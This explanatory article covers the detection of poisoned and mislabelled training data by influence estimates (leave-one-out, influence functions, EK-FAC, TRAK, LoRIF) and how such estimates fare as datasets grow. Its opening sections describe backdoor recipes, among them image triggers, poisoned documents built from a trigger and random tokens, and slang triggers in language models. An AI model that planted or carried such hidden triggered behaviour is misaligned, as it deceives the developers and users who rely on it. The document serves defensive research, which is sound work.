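# Finding poisoned training examples by their influence and subspace sensitivity, and what happens as datasets grow

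## What is a poisoned training example, and what does it mean to measure its influence?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples, such as labelled photographs, sentences, conversations or snippets of code. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model does what the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms by sending it traffic with fake patterns. Later attacks targeted spam filters, image classifiers and language models.

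Statisticians have long studied how much a fitted result depends on one observation. The simplest way is to drop the observation, fit again and compare the results. For a poisoning attack to work, the poisoned example has to change the model, alone or with others. Measuring how much each example changes the model might therefore reveal a poisoned one, even if it looks normal to a reader.

### Poisoned, mislabelled, or merely odd

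A poisoned example is a training example that someone has inserted or altered to change what the model learns. A mislabelled example is one whose label is wrong, by accident or by design. Some examples are both, as when an attacker who controls the labels flips them. But many wrong labels are accidental. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) attributes them to datasets that have become too large to curate carefully, with material scraped from the web and labelled by rules of thumb or by non-expert crowd workers. A poisoned example can also have a correct label. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit any file but antivirus software assigns the label.

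A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic recipe for images. The attacker takes ordinary photographs, gives them the wrong label and adds a trigger, such as a small yellow sticker. Because the content of each picture contradicts its label, only the sticker predicts the label, and the model learns to rely on it. In one early demonstration, a sticker on a stop sign made the classifier report a speed limit sign.

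Poisoned text can be just as crude. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of a public text, a trigger string, and 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A model trained on enough of these documents writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. A trigger can also be a style of writing. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately backdoored language models, one trigger is the token "pls" and another is Gen-Z slang in the prompt.

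*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions for a successful backdoor. Models trained on the poisoned data must respond to the trigger, and on inputs without the trigger they must perform about as well as models trained on clean data. Ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger, so testing on them tends to miss the backdoor.

An outlier is an example that lies far from the rest of the data, and it need not be poisoned. It may be a faulty measurement or a good photograph of a very rare breed of dog. Robust statistics has long looked for poison among outliers, assuming that most of the data come from a distribution whose shape the statistician knows and that an adversary chose the small remainder. Khaddaj and colleagues object that nobody has such a description for images. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large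 public collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. A cat in a hat is a little unusual, but the label "cat" is still correct. After training on these pictures, the model was pushed towards answering "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. Adding a tennis ball to a picture works as a trigger for the "tennis ball" class even when nobody has tampered with the dataset.

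Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature, so every defence must make one. Filters based on influence assume that a poisoned example changes the model more than a clean one does, or changes it in a recognisably different direction. This assumption could fail because an attacker may spread the attack over many examples that each have little influence, while a rare clean example may have a lot. Khaddaj and colleagues also note that many features a model needs to perform well on new inputs appear in only a few training examples, so removing everything unusual would harm its performance.

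### What the defender has to work with

The defender usually faces more data than anyone could read. The training sets of Souly and colleagues ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At 300 tokens a minute, day and night, one person would need about 1,650 years to read the largest. Commercial corpora can be far bigger. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers scrape this text from many public sources. When a list of training pages is published, an attacker may be able to buy some of the web domains on it and replace their content. NIST says that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

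A trusted clean sample would help. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists defences that use a small clean set and access to the model's internals to recognise a poisoned model or train the bad behaviour out of it. With scraped data the defender usually has no such set because, as Goldblum and colleagues stress, no trustworthy person supervised the collection. Checking a few thousand examples by hand would produce a roughly clean set, though even a careful reader would presumably accept a poisoned example that looks ordinary, such as a cat in a hat.

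Sometimes the defender also has a bad output that the model has already produced. NIST uses the term "poison forensics" for tracing an attack seen in use back to the training examples that caused it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies this to programming assistants. It starts with one malicious code completion and looks for the examples responsible in the fine-tuning data, the smaller dataset on which a developer further trains an already trained model.

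The same approach can find harmful data that nobody planted. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored all 939,343 examples in a fine-tuning dataset against a collection of unsafe responses. Each score measured how closely the change to the model from training on that example would align with the change from training on the unsafe responses. The goal was to find examples that weaken a model's safety training but that content filters struggle to catch because the text itself is harmless.

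### Leaving one example out

The leave-one-out effect is the change in a model's output or loss when one example is removed and the model is trained again. The loss is a number for how wrong the model is on a given input, lower being better. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write the effect of a training example z on a test input q as a difference:

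effect of z on q = (loss on q after training without z) − (loss on q after training with z)

A positive result means z was helping, because removing it raised the loss, and a negative result means z was doing harm.

A sample mean is about the smallest model on which to measure influence. If 99 of 100 values are 0 and the other is 100, their mean is 1. Removing the 100 lowers the mean to 0, a change of 1. Removing one of the zeros raises it to 100/99, or about 1.01, a change of about 0.01. The 100 therefore has 99 times the influence of any other value. In general, removing a value x from n values with mean m shifts the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1). The shift depends on how far the value lies from the mean and how many values there are, both of which matter later on.

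A single value can change the mean by any amount. If the odd value had been a million, removing it would have moved the mean by 10,000. Least-squares regression, which fits a straight line through points, has the same weakness. Hammoudeh and Lowd show a single stray point tilting the line so far that it predicts all the other points badly. By contrast, the median of the 100 values is 0 with or without the odd value.

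Leaving one out takes a lot of computation for a modern model. Covering a dataset of n examples requires n + 1 training runs, and for the largest models even one run is beyond most organisations. Training also involves chance, in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data with different random seeds will differ. This variation, called seed noise, can hide the effect of removing a single example. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many runs. Researchers therefore mostly estimate the effect without retraining, using a formula called the influence function, and use actual retraining as the standard for checking the estimates.

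### Influence on what, and of how many

The loss in the definition is measured on a query, which is the input or behaviour whose dependence on the training data we want to measure. In the toy dataset, let the query be a new value of 0 and let the loss be the squared error of the mean as a prediction of that value. The loss is 1 with the 100 in the dataset and 0 without it, so the 100 was harmful to this query.

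When the poison plants a backdoor, its measured influence depends heavily on the query. A poisoned example may have a large influence on a query that contains the trigger and almost none on a query without it, since the attacker wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. A defender who has caught a bad output has a suitable query, but a defender who hasn't caught one doesn't know the trigger and so can't write a query that contains it.

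Self-influence needs no separate query because it uses the training example itself. It measures how much worse the model does on an example when it has not trained on it. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat this as a measure of memorisation. In the toy dataset, the squared error on the value 100 is 9,801 when that value is in the sample and 10,000 when it is not, so its self-influence is 199, compared with about 0.02 for one of the zeros. An example scores high if the model can get it right only by training on it, which is often true of wrongly labelled examples but also of the rare dog.

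Group influence is the effect of removing a set of examples together, which need not equal the sum of their individual effects. Suppose a rule returns the most common of seven labels, and an attacker has written five of them. Removing any one of the five leaves the answer the same, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing all five changes the answer. The general reason, according to *Integrated Influence* (2025), is that removing one example takes out only the information unique to it, while whatever it shares with similar examples stays in the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a set of related examples is often larger than the sum of their individual effects.

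When influence is measured by adding examples, the error can instead be an overestimate. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) gives the example of two near-duplicates that each look highly influential alone, although adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. This is a practical problem for anyone who scores examples individually, because attackers rarely use only one poisoned example and often make them from a template.

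### Directions in the data

Subspace sensitivity can start from the data alone, without a trained model. If each example is a list of numbers, a dataset is a cloud of points, usually longer in some directions than in others. The subspace is spanned by the few directions along which the data vary most, like the flat sheet that best fits a pancake-shaped cloud. Those directions are computed from the points, so removing a point can rotate them.

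A small example shows how far one point can turn the direction of greatest variation. Suppose 98 points lie on a horizontal line, half at −1 and half at 1, and one more point lies directly above the centre at a height of 10. The spread along a direction is the sum of squared distances from the average in that direction. It is 98 horizontally and about 99 vertically, with nearly all the vertical spread due to the high point, so the direction of greatest variation is vertical. Deleting the high point removes the vertical spread and turns that direction by 90 degrees. If the point were at a height of 3, the vertical spread would be only about 9, and deleting the point would not change the direction. The size of the turn depends on both the point and the gap in spread between the leading direction and the next.

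Similarly, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, observe that an example has more influence on a trained model when it pulls the parameters in a direction in which the other data vary little, because moving that way barely increases the loss on the other examples.

### Scoring a filter

A filter gives every example a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples contains 10 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 20 examples.

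| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 12 | 978 | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the filter scores a random poisoned example above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, Reddy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.865 for one model, meaning the insecure example scored higher in about 87 of every 100 random pairs.

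A figure like that can make a filter look better than it is, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare poisoned examples are. Suppose the dataset grows to a million examples but still contains only the table's 10 poisoned ones, and the filter still catches 8 of them and flags clean examples at the same rate. Recall and AUROC can stay unchanged, but the filter now flags about 12,000 clean examples, and only about one in 1,500 flagged examples is poisoned.

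An example's influence score can also shrink as the dataset grows. If the value of 100 sits among 999,999 zeros, removing it shifts the mean by 0.0001, instead of by 1 as before. That is still far more than removing any of the zeros would, so an exact calculation could pick it out. But scores for a neural network are estimates, and its training is noisy. The attack itself need not weaken as the data grow. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every corpus size they tried. The question is whether a filter can still detect a poisoned example when its individual effect is so small.

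## How is leave-one-out influence estimated without retraining, and how accurate is it?

In linear regression, a short formula gives the exact effect of deleting an example without refitting the model. Estimates for neural networks approximate the same calculation, and one of their main errors appears even when they are applied to linear regression.

### The exact answer in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum of an example's features. Write x_i for the list of features of example i, and X for the table with one such list in each of its n rows and one feature in each of its d columns. Least squares chooses the coefficients β that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Deleting example i and fitting again changes the coefficients by

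change in β = −(XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i e_i / (1 − h_i)

Here e_i = y_i − x_iᵀβ is the residual, the fitted model's error on example i. XᵀX is a d by d matrix describing how much the features vary and how they vary together. The leverage h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i lies between 0 and 1 and is the amount the model's prediction for example i rises when y_i rises by 1. The leverages normally add to d, so their average is d/n. The sample mean is the special case with a single feature that always equals 1. Then h_i is 1/n, and the formula reduces to the shift of (m − x)/(n − 1) given earlier.

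Suppose we fit a line through the origin to five points, four at x = 1, y = 0 and a stray one at x = 2, y = 4. The best slope is 1. XᵀX is 8, and the stray point has a leverage of 4/8 = 0.5 and a residual of 4 − 2 = 2. The formula gives a change of −(1/8) × 2 × 2 / 0.5 = −1, so deleting the stray point takes the slope from 1 to 0, which is correct because the other four points all have y = 0.

Dividing the stray point's residual by 1 − h_i gives 4, the error that a line fitted without the point would make on it. Including the point pulls the line halfway towards it, which halves its residual. A poisoned example can look well fitted for the same reason.

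Estimating influence takes far less computation than retraining because it reuses one matrix inverse for every example. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) reports timings for a model that analyses spectra for the Ariel space telescope, with a form of linear regression as its last layer. Calculating the influence of 6,810 training points in each of five data splits took 75 seconds. Retraining without each point in turn would have taken about 24 hours.

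### From deletion to a derivative

Most models have no exact formula for the effect of deleting a training example. The influence function, which Hampel introduced to robust statistics in 1974, estimates that effect by extrapolating from a tiny change in the example's weight.

Let ℓ_j(θ) be the loss on training example j when the model has parameters θ, and suppose that training finds the parameters θ̂ with the smallest total loss. Give example i a weight w, where w = 1 is the normal dataset and w = 0 is the dataset without it. At the minimum, the slopes of the losses cancel out:

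Σ_{j≠i} ∇ℓ_j(θ̂) + w ∇ℓ_i(θ̂) = 0

The gradient ∇ℓ_j lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. If w changes slightly, θ̂ has to move so that the slopes still cancel. Differentiating the equation with respect to w, at w = 1, gives

∇ℓ_i(θ̂) + H (dθ̂/dw) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss and describes its curvature. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives dθ̂/dw = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i(θ̂). Deleting the example lowers w by 1. If the parameters kept moving at the same rate all the way, they would change by

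change in θ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂)

To get the effect on a query q, multiply this change by the gradient of the query's loss:

effect of i on q ≈ ∇ℓ_q(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂)

As before, a positive value means the example helped. The score is large when training on the example and training on the query would move the parameters in similar directions, with more weight on directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

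For linear regression, this recipe gives −(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i e_i, which is the exact formula without the factor 1/(1 − h_i). The factor is missing because the derivative uses the curvature of the full dataset, whereas deleting an example also removes its share of the curvature. In the five-point example, the curvature is 8 with the stray point and 4 without it, so the influence function gives a change of 0.5 when the true change is 1. In general, the estimate is the true change multiplied by 1 − h_i, which is 99% of the true change at a leverage of 0.01, 50% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.9.

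Estimates of a change in loss contain another error. As *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* explains, the method uses two linear approximations, one for how the parameters change as the weight falls and one for how the query's loss changes as the parameters move. Deleting the stray point raises the squared error on that point from 4 to 16, an increase of 12, but the influence function estimates an increase of only 4.

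### Putting the leverage back

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore the missing factor. For each example, they use the curvature of the loss on the remaining data to take a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. The step is exact in linear regression because the loss is quadratic. It is only approximate in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two classes, but Pregibon observed in 1981 that it was remarkably accurate.

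The correction adds almost no computation for logistic regression, because it only divides the plain estimate by 1 − h_i. The leverage of example i is h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i, where p_i is the probability that the model predicts for that example. An example that the model classifies with near certainty therefore has little leverage, however unusual its features.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the plain and rescaled estimates on five two-class problems involving photographs, emails and sound clips. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, chosen at random, by similarity or by high estimated influence. Then they refitted the model and compared the actual changes in its predictions and losses with the estimates. On almost every problem, the rescaled estimates were close to the true values, while the plain ones were usually too small. On cats versus dogs, the plain estimates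 also ranked the removed sets in the wrong order of importance. The rescaled estimates were less accurate on the sound clips. The improvement is shown in plots, without a single number to summarize it.

The size of the gain depended on the ratio of features to examples. With 512 features and tens of thousands of film reviews, the two estimates nearly agreed, but the plain one got worse as Rubinstein and Hopkins cut the number of reviews. With 2,048 features and only 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, the two agreed only under strong regularisation. Regularisation penalises large coefficients, which adds curvature that remains when an example is deleted.

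If all examples have similar leverage, the plain estimate shrinks every score by about the same factor and leaves the ranking intact. Rubinstein and Hopkins offer this as the reason earlier researchers found the estimates too small but well correlated with the truth. A poisoned example with unusual features could have high leverage, which would shrink its score more than the others. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe simple poisoning attacks that the plain estimate would miss and the rescaled one would catch, although they don't expect rescaling to be a secure defence in general.

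Both methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual effects. For linear regression on random data with n examples and d features, Rubinstein and Hopkins show that the rescaled sum stays accurate while the number of removed examples is well below n/√d. An earlier guarantee for the plain method required removing fewer than about n/d² examples. With a million examples and 100 features, those limits are 100,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

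However, the guarantee assumes that different examples pull the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, whereas copies pull them in the same direction. Suppose the five-point example contains a second copy of the stray point. The slope is then 4/3, and deleting both copies returns it to 0. The plain estimates for the two copies add up to 0.44 and the rescaled ones to 0.67, which is only half the true change. Poisoned documents made from one template would presumably cause the same problem.

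### Curvature for large networks

For a large neural network, the Hessian H is too large to write down. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. Many methods start from the Gauss-Newton approximation, GᵀG + λI, where each row of G is the gradient of one training example, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number, called damping, that ensures the matrix has an inverse. This matrix is as large as H, so large networks require further shortcuts.

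**Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC)** estimates the Hessian one layer at a time. One of GPT-2 small's larger layers has 768 inputs, 3,072 outputs and 2.4 million weights, so that layer's part of the Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with a product of two smaller matrices that have about 10 million entries in total. One describes how the inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at the outputs do. EK-FAC refines this by correcting the amount of curvature along each main direction. According to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026), Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method ignores curvature that links different layers and treats a layer's inputs as unrelated to its output gradients. It also stores no training gradients, so each new batch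 of queries requires computing them all again.

TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) shortens gradients by random projection. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces its d entries to a much smaller number k and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way.) TRAK then treats the network as a linear model with k features and applies a version of the deletion formula. A defender can store the short gradients and reuse them for any query, but the projection discards information. The full formula also has a denominator like 1 − h_i. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that TRAK's developers dropped this denominator because leaving it out made little difference in their tests.

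TracIn, a gradient-tracing method from 2020, estimates influence without using curvature. For each copy of the model saved during training (a checkpoint), it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient. It then sums these products, weighted by the size of the training steps. This can detect an example that mattered early in training, and it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. But it only works if the checkpoints were kept, and without curvature it can't give extra weight to directions that only a few examples determine.

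**Low-rank storage.** Storing a gradient for every training example takes a lot of space, even when the gradients are shortened. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) arranges each layer's projected gradient as a table and stores it as the product of one column and one row, or a few of each. A 768 by 192 table has 147,456 entries, while one column and one row have 960 in total. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature. Both steps lose detail, but the space they save allows a larger projection, which in the paper's tests usually improved accuracy by more than the compression reduced it.

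Li and colleagues compared several of these methods on GPT-2 small, with about 233,000 blocks of Wikipedia text as training data and 487 queries. They retrained the model on subsets containing half the data and scored each method on how well it predicted the ranking of the results, with 1 being a perfect score. LoGRA, in the table, is a projection method similar to TRAK that needs less memory for its random matrices.

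| Method | Score | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large setting | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, large setting | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium setting | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium setting | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient dot product, no curvature | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

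The last row is roughly TracIn with only the final checkpoint, and its low score suggests that curvature matters a lot here. EK-FAC was the most accurate but took hundreds of times as long as the projection methods. The times exclude the initial pass over the training data, which every method needs.

Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining a model that large many times was not feasible, so they trained it for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the query's answer became. The increase was about 2.2 times as large with LoRIF's picks as with LoGRA's. On a model with 7 billion parameters, they also tried picking the examples whose internal representations in the model were most similar to the query's. A language model used as a judge rated those picks more relevant to the queries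 than LoGRA's, but training on them raised the answer's probability only about a quarter as much. An example that resembles the query may therefore have had little influence on the model's answer.

### A different question from leave-one-out

The derivation assumes that training stops at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction. Both conditions usually fail for neural networks. Developers tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse.

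In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Researchers at the time often approximated the inverse Hessian by random sampling, which *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* describes as a source of unreliable estimates in deep learning. Later methods such as EK-FAC avoid that sampling, so the 2021 results are a poor guide to how accurate current methods are.

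Bae and colleagues argued in 2022, in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, that better computation would not remove the disagreement. With damping and Gauss-Newton curvature, they showed, the influence function approximates something other than the leave-one-out effect. They called it the proximal Bregman response. It starts from the trained parameters θ̂ and looks for parameters θ that minimise

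Σ_j D(f_j(θ), f_j(θ̂)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² − ℓ_i(θ)

Here f_j is the model's output on training example j, and D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one. For a squared-error loss, D is a squared distance. The sum over D keeps the model's predictions close to what they were, and the term with λ does the same for its parameters. Subtracting ℓ_i favors a higher loss on example i. The solution is a model that has partly unlearned example i while changing as little else as possible. Retraining from scratch doesn't penalize distance from the original model, so it may produce a quite different one.

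Damping alone can change the estimate a lot. In the five-point example, where the curvature is 8, a λ of 8 would cut the estimated change in slope from 0.5 to 0.25, while the true change is 1.

Bae and colleagues nevertheless thought the response useful for many of the intended purposes, including finding influential or mislabelled examples. That seems right for a filter, which only has to rank suspicious examples above the rest. If unlearning one example undoes a bad output, that example is worth inspecting, even if retraining without it would have produced the same output. The response is less useful for predicting what a model retrained without a given example will do.

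Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. Its weaknesses include seed noise and missed group effects, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). Recent tests have therefore checked both how well the estimates match retraining and whether the top-ranked examples are relevant.

### Tests against retraining

The most direct check is a leave-one-out experiment by Li and colleagues. They selected 50 blocks at random from a set of 1,024 blocks of text. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on the full set and once with each of the 50 selected blocks left out in turn, for a total of 2,550 runs. All runs with the same seed used the same starting weights and data order, so only the missing block differed. They averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the seeds to reduce noise.

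Li and colleagues then compared the estimated ranking of the 50 blocks with the measured one for each of 487 queries. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. At 0.40, a ranking typically puts more than a third of pairs in the wrong order. Some of the disagreement may come from noise remaining in the measured effects. But the setting was favourable, because the dataset was tiny and the scores were averaged over 50 trained models, whereas a defender usually has one. The test did not include EK-FAC.

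Randomly chosen blocks mostly have small effects, which are hard to rank. A filter depends more on the highest-scored blocks, where the evidence is better. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the 128 blocks that LoRIF scored highest for a query, out of about 233,000, and retrained. The query's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, rose by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-scored blocks lowered it by 0.07. Removing the blocks LoGRA chose had almost the same effects. The experiment used only ten queries and no random removals for comparison, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but perplexity changed in the predicted direction at both ends of the ranking.

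Tong and colleagues' theory of TRAK supports the same conclusion. In their analysis, a training example's true influence on itself is larger than its true influence on an unrelated query by a factor of about ‖β*‖, the norm of the true parameter vector, which they assume is large. Treating the network as linear introduces errors about as large as the influence itself, so TRAK's scores are not reliable measurements, and their exact order can differ considerably from the true one. But this linearization preserves the gap between large and small influences. Using a deletion formula instead of refitting the linear model adds negligible error.

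The projection can close the gap between an example's influence on itself and its influence on unrelated queries. Reducing d dimensions to k multiplies the first by about k/d and the second by about √(k/d), so keeping a quarter of the dimensions halves the ratio between them. Tong and colleagues checked this on a classifier with 200 parameters by dividing the 5th percentile of self-influence by the 95th percentile of influence on unrelated queries. When this ratio is above 1, the two groups barely overlap. It was 1.66 for the true influences, 1.11 for TRAK with half the dimensions, 0.89 with a quarter and 0.42 with a tenth.

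Projections for large models must discard far more of the gradient. For the model with 70 billion parameters, Li and colleagues' LoGRA setting kept about one gradient dimension in 260,000, while the larger of their LoRIF settings kept one in 4,096. The main theorems of Tong and colleagues cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, so how much separation remains in such cases is an open question. LoRIF's better results with larger projections fit the theory.

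### Tests on language-model pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores can be used to find the relevant kind of training text. They made a filtered copy of the training data without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one GPT-2-type model on all the data and another on the filtered copy. They kept the test questions that only the full model answered correctly, because the removed sentences had presumably taught it those answers. They then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question had the property. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and each attribution run scored a sample of about five million sentences.

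The questions came in pairs that differed only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right construction. The figure was at most 51% for two other constructions, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts such as which country a city is the capital of.

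K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, a projection method called TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest overall. BM25, a standard keyword search that uses no model, found the reflexives perfectly. It matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on everything else.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy", even though it contains no reflexive. For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences in one setting mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points, so the models must have drawn on other text as well. Some of the misses, though, came from the method. Sindlinger and colleagues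 had scaled all gradients to the same length to stop examples with very large gradients from dominating, and this gave extra weight to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These experiments used one random seed and fairly small models, and they measured relevance, not the effect of removing a single sentence. For reflexives and for words like "anymore" that need a negative context, the method found the right training text only when Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the influence on the incorrect version of a sentence from the influence on the correct one. A defender may not have such a pair to compare, but someone who already knew a backdoor's trigger could make one from a prompt with the trigger and the same prompt without it.

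## How well do influence scores pick out poisoned and mislabelled examples?

A defender can use influence to filter training data in two ways. The first is to rank every example by its self-influence, which can be done without any sign that something is wrong and works best on isolated label errors. The second is to start from a bad output and rank examples by their influence on it, which works best on coordinated poison.

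### Why the two rankings differ

A single mislabelled example tends to have high self-influence because similar examples have the correct label. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the other cat pictures train the model to predict "cat".

This ranking can miss coordinated poison because deleting one poisoned example leaves the others, which have a similar effect on the model. In the five-point regression, deleting the stray point raised the squared error on that point by 12. With two copies of the point in the data, deleting one raises the error by only about 2.2, because the other still pulls the line towards it. With three copies, the increase is about 0.8.

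A bad output is a better starting point for finding such examples, because the attacker made all of them to produce it. Methods that compare gradients also help, because they give similar scores to similar examples, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) point out in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. If one poisoned example scores high for the bad output, its near-copies should too, even though the true leave-one-out effect of each copy may be close to zero.

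A defender who hasn't seen a bad output but has some examples with verified labels can instead look for training examples that make the model's predictions on the verified examples worse.

### Mislabelled examples

In 2017, Koh and Liang tested whether self-influence helps find mislabelled emails. They flipped 10% of the training labels at random in a set of spam and ordinary messages, then simulated a person checking the messages in order of self-influence and correcting the wrong labels. The classifier's accuracy recovered after fewer checks than when the person checked messages at random or in order of training loss. Their classifier was linear, though, and influence estimates are more reliable for linear classifiers than for deep networks.

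In a harder test, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*) trained a deep network on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 20% of the pictures wrong labels. They ranked the training pictures by how much each one harmed the model's predictions on a separate set of 5,000 pictures with verified labels, rather than by self-influence.

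They measured the predictions by the loss, the logit of the correct class, and the margin. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a class before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the margin is the gap between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the others. The table shows what share of the top-ranked 10% of pictures had wrong labels. Picking at random would give about 20%.

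| Estimator | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, final model | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function, sampled inverse Hessian | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Using the logit, TracIn placed about 3,700 of the dataset's roughly 9,000 mislabelled pictures in its top 4,500. Removing those 4,500 and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when TracIn chose the pictures using the loss. Switching from the loss to the logit helped TracIn a lot but hurt the influence function, so no single measure was best for every estimator.

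TracIn with the loss had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, even though more than half of its top-ranked pictures had wrong labels. AUROC measures the whole ranking, whereas a person checking labels looks only at the top.

These results depend on 5,000 verified labels, one for every nine training images, which many defenders won't have. Li and colleagues also spread the errors randomly across the classes. If human annotators repeated the same mistake, such as confusing two dog breeds, the wrong labels would reinforce one another much as poisoned examples do, and would probably be harder to find.

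### Early tests on poison

Early attempts to find backdoors with influence scores had mixed results. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put a trigger on 20 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and scored every picture with an influence function. Only 2 of the 20 ranked in the top 190. A random selection of 190 would have included about 0.08 of them on average, so the scores did better than chance, but 188 of the 190 pictures were clean.

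Better estimates of influence wouldn't have solved the problem, because many of the poisoned pictures had true leave-one-out effects nearly as low as those of clean ones. Lin and colleagues found this by retraining the model 39 times, each time leaving out one picture. The pictures left out included all 20 poisoned ones, the 10 with the highest influence scores and the 10 with the lowest.

Another of their experiments suggests why. With 50 poisoned pictures in the data, they could remove up to half of the training set at random without changing the model's confidence in the wrong label. The attack had more poisoned pictures than it needed, so removing any single one made little difference.

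They therefore measured instead the average effect of adding a picture to random subsets of the data, some small enough that one more poisoned picture matters. They trained about 2,500 models on different subsets and used a regression to work out which pictures made the wrong label more likely. On the dataset with 20 poisoned pictures, this method had a precision of 95% and a recall of 59%. That many training runs may be practical for a small image classifier, but not for a large language model.

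Because the method starts from a bad output, it could also distinguish between attacks. Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and 20 poisoned pictures. For each attack, the method identified the pictures responsible with a precision of at least 96%. An outlier detector put nearly all the poisoned pictures in one group, along with many clean ones.

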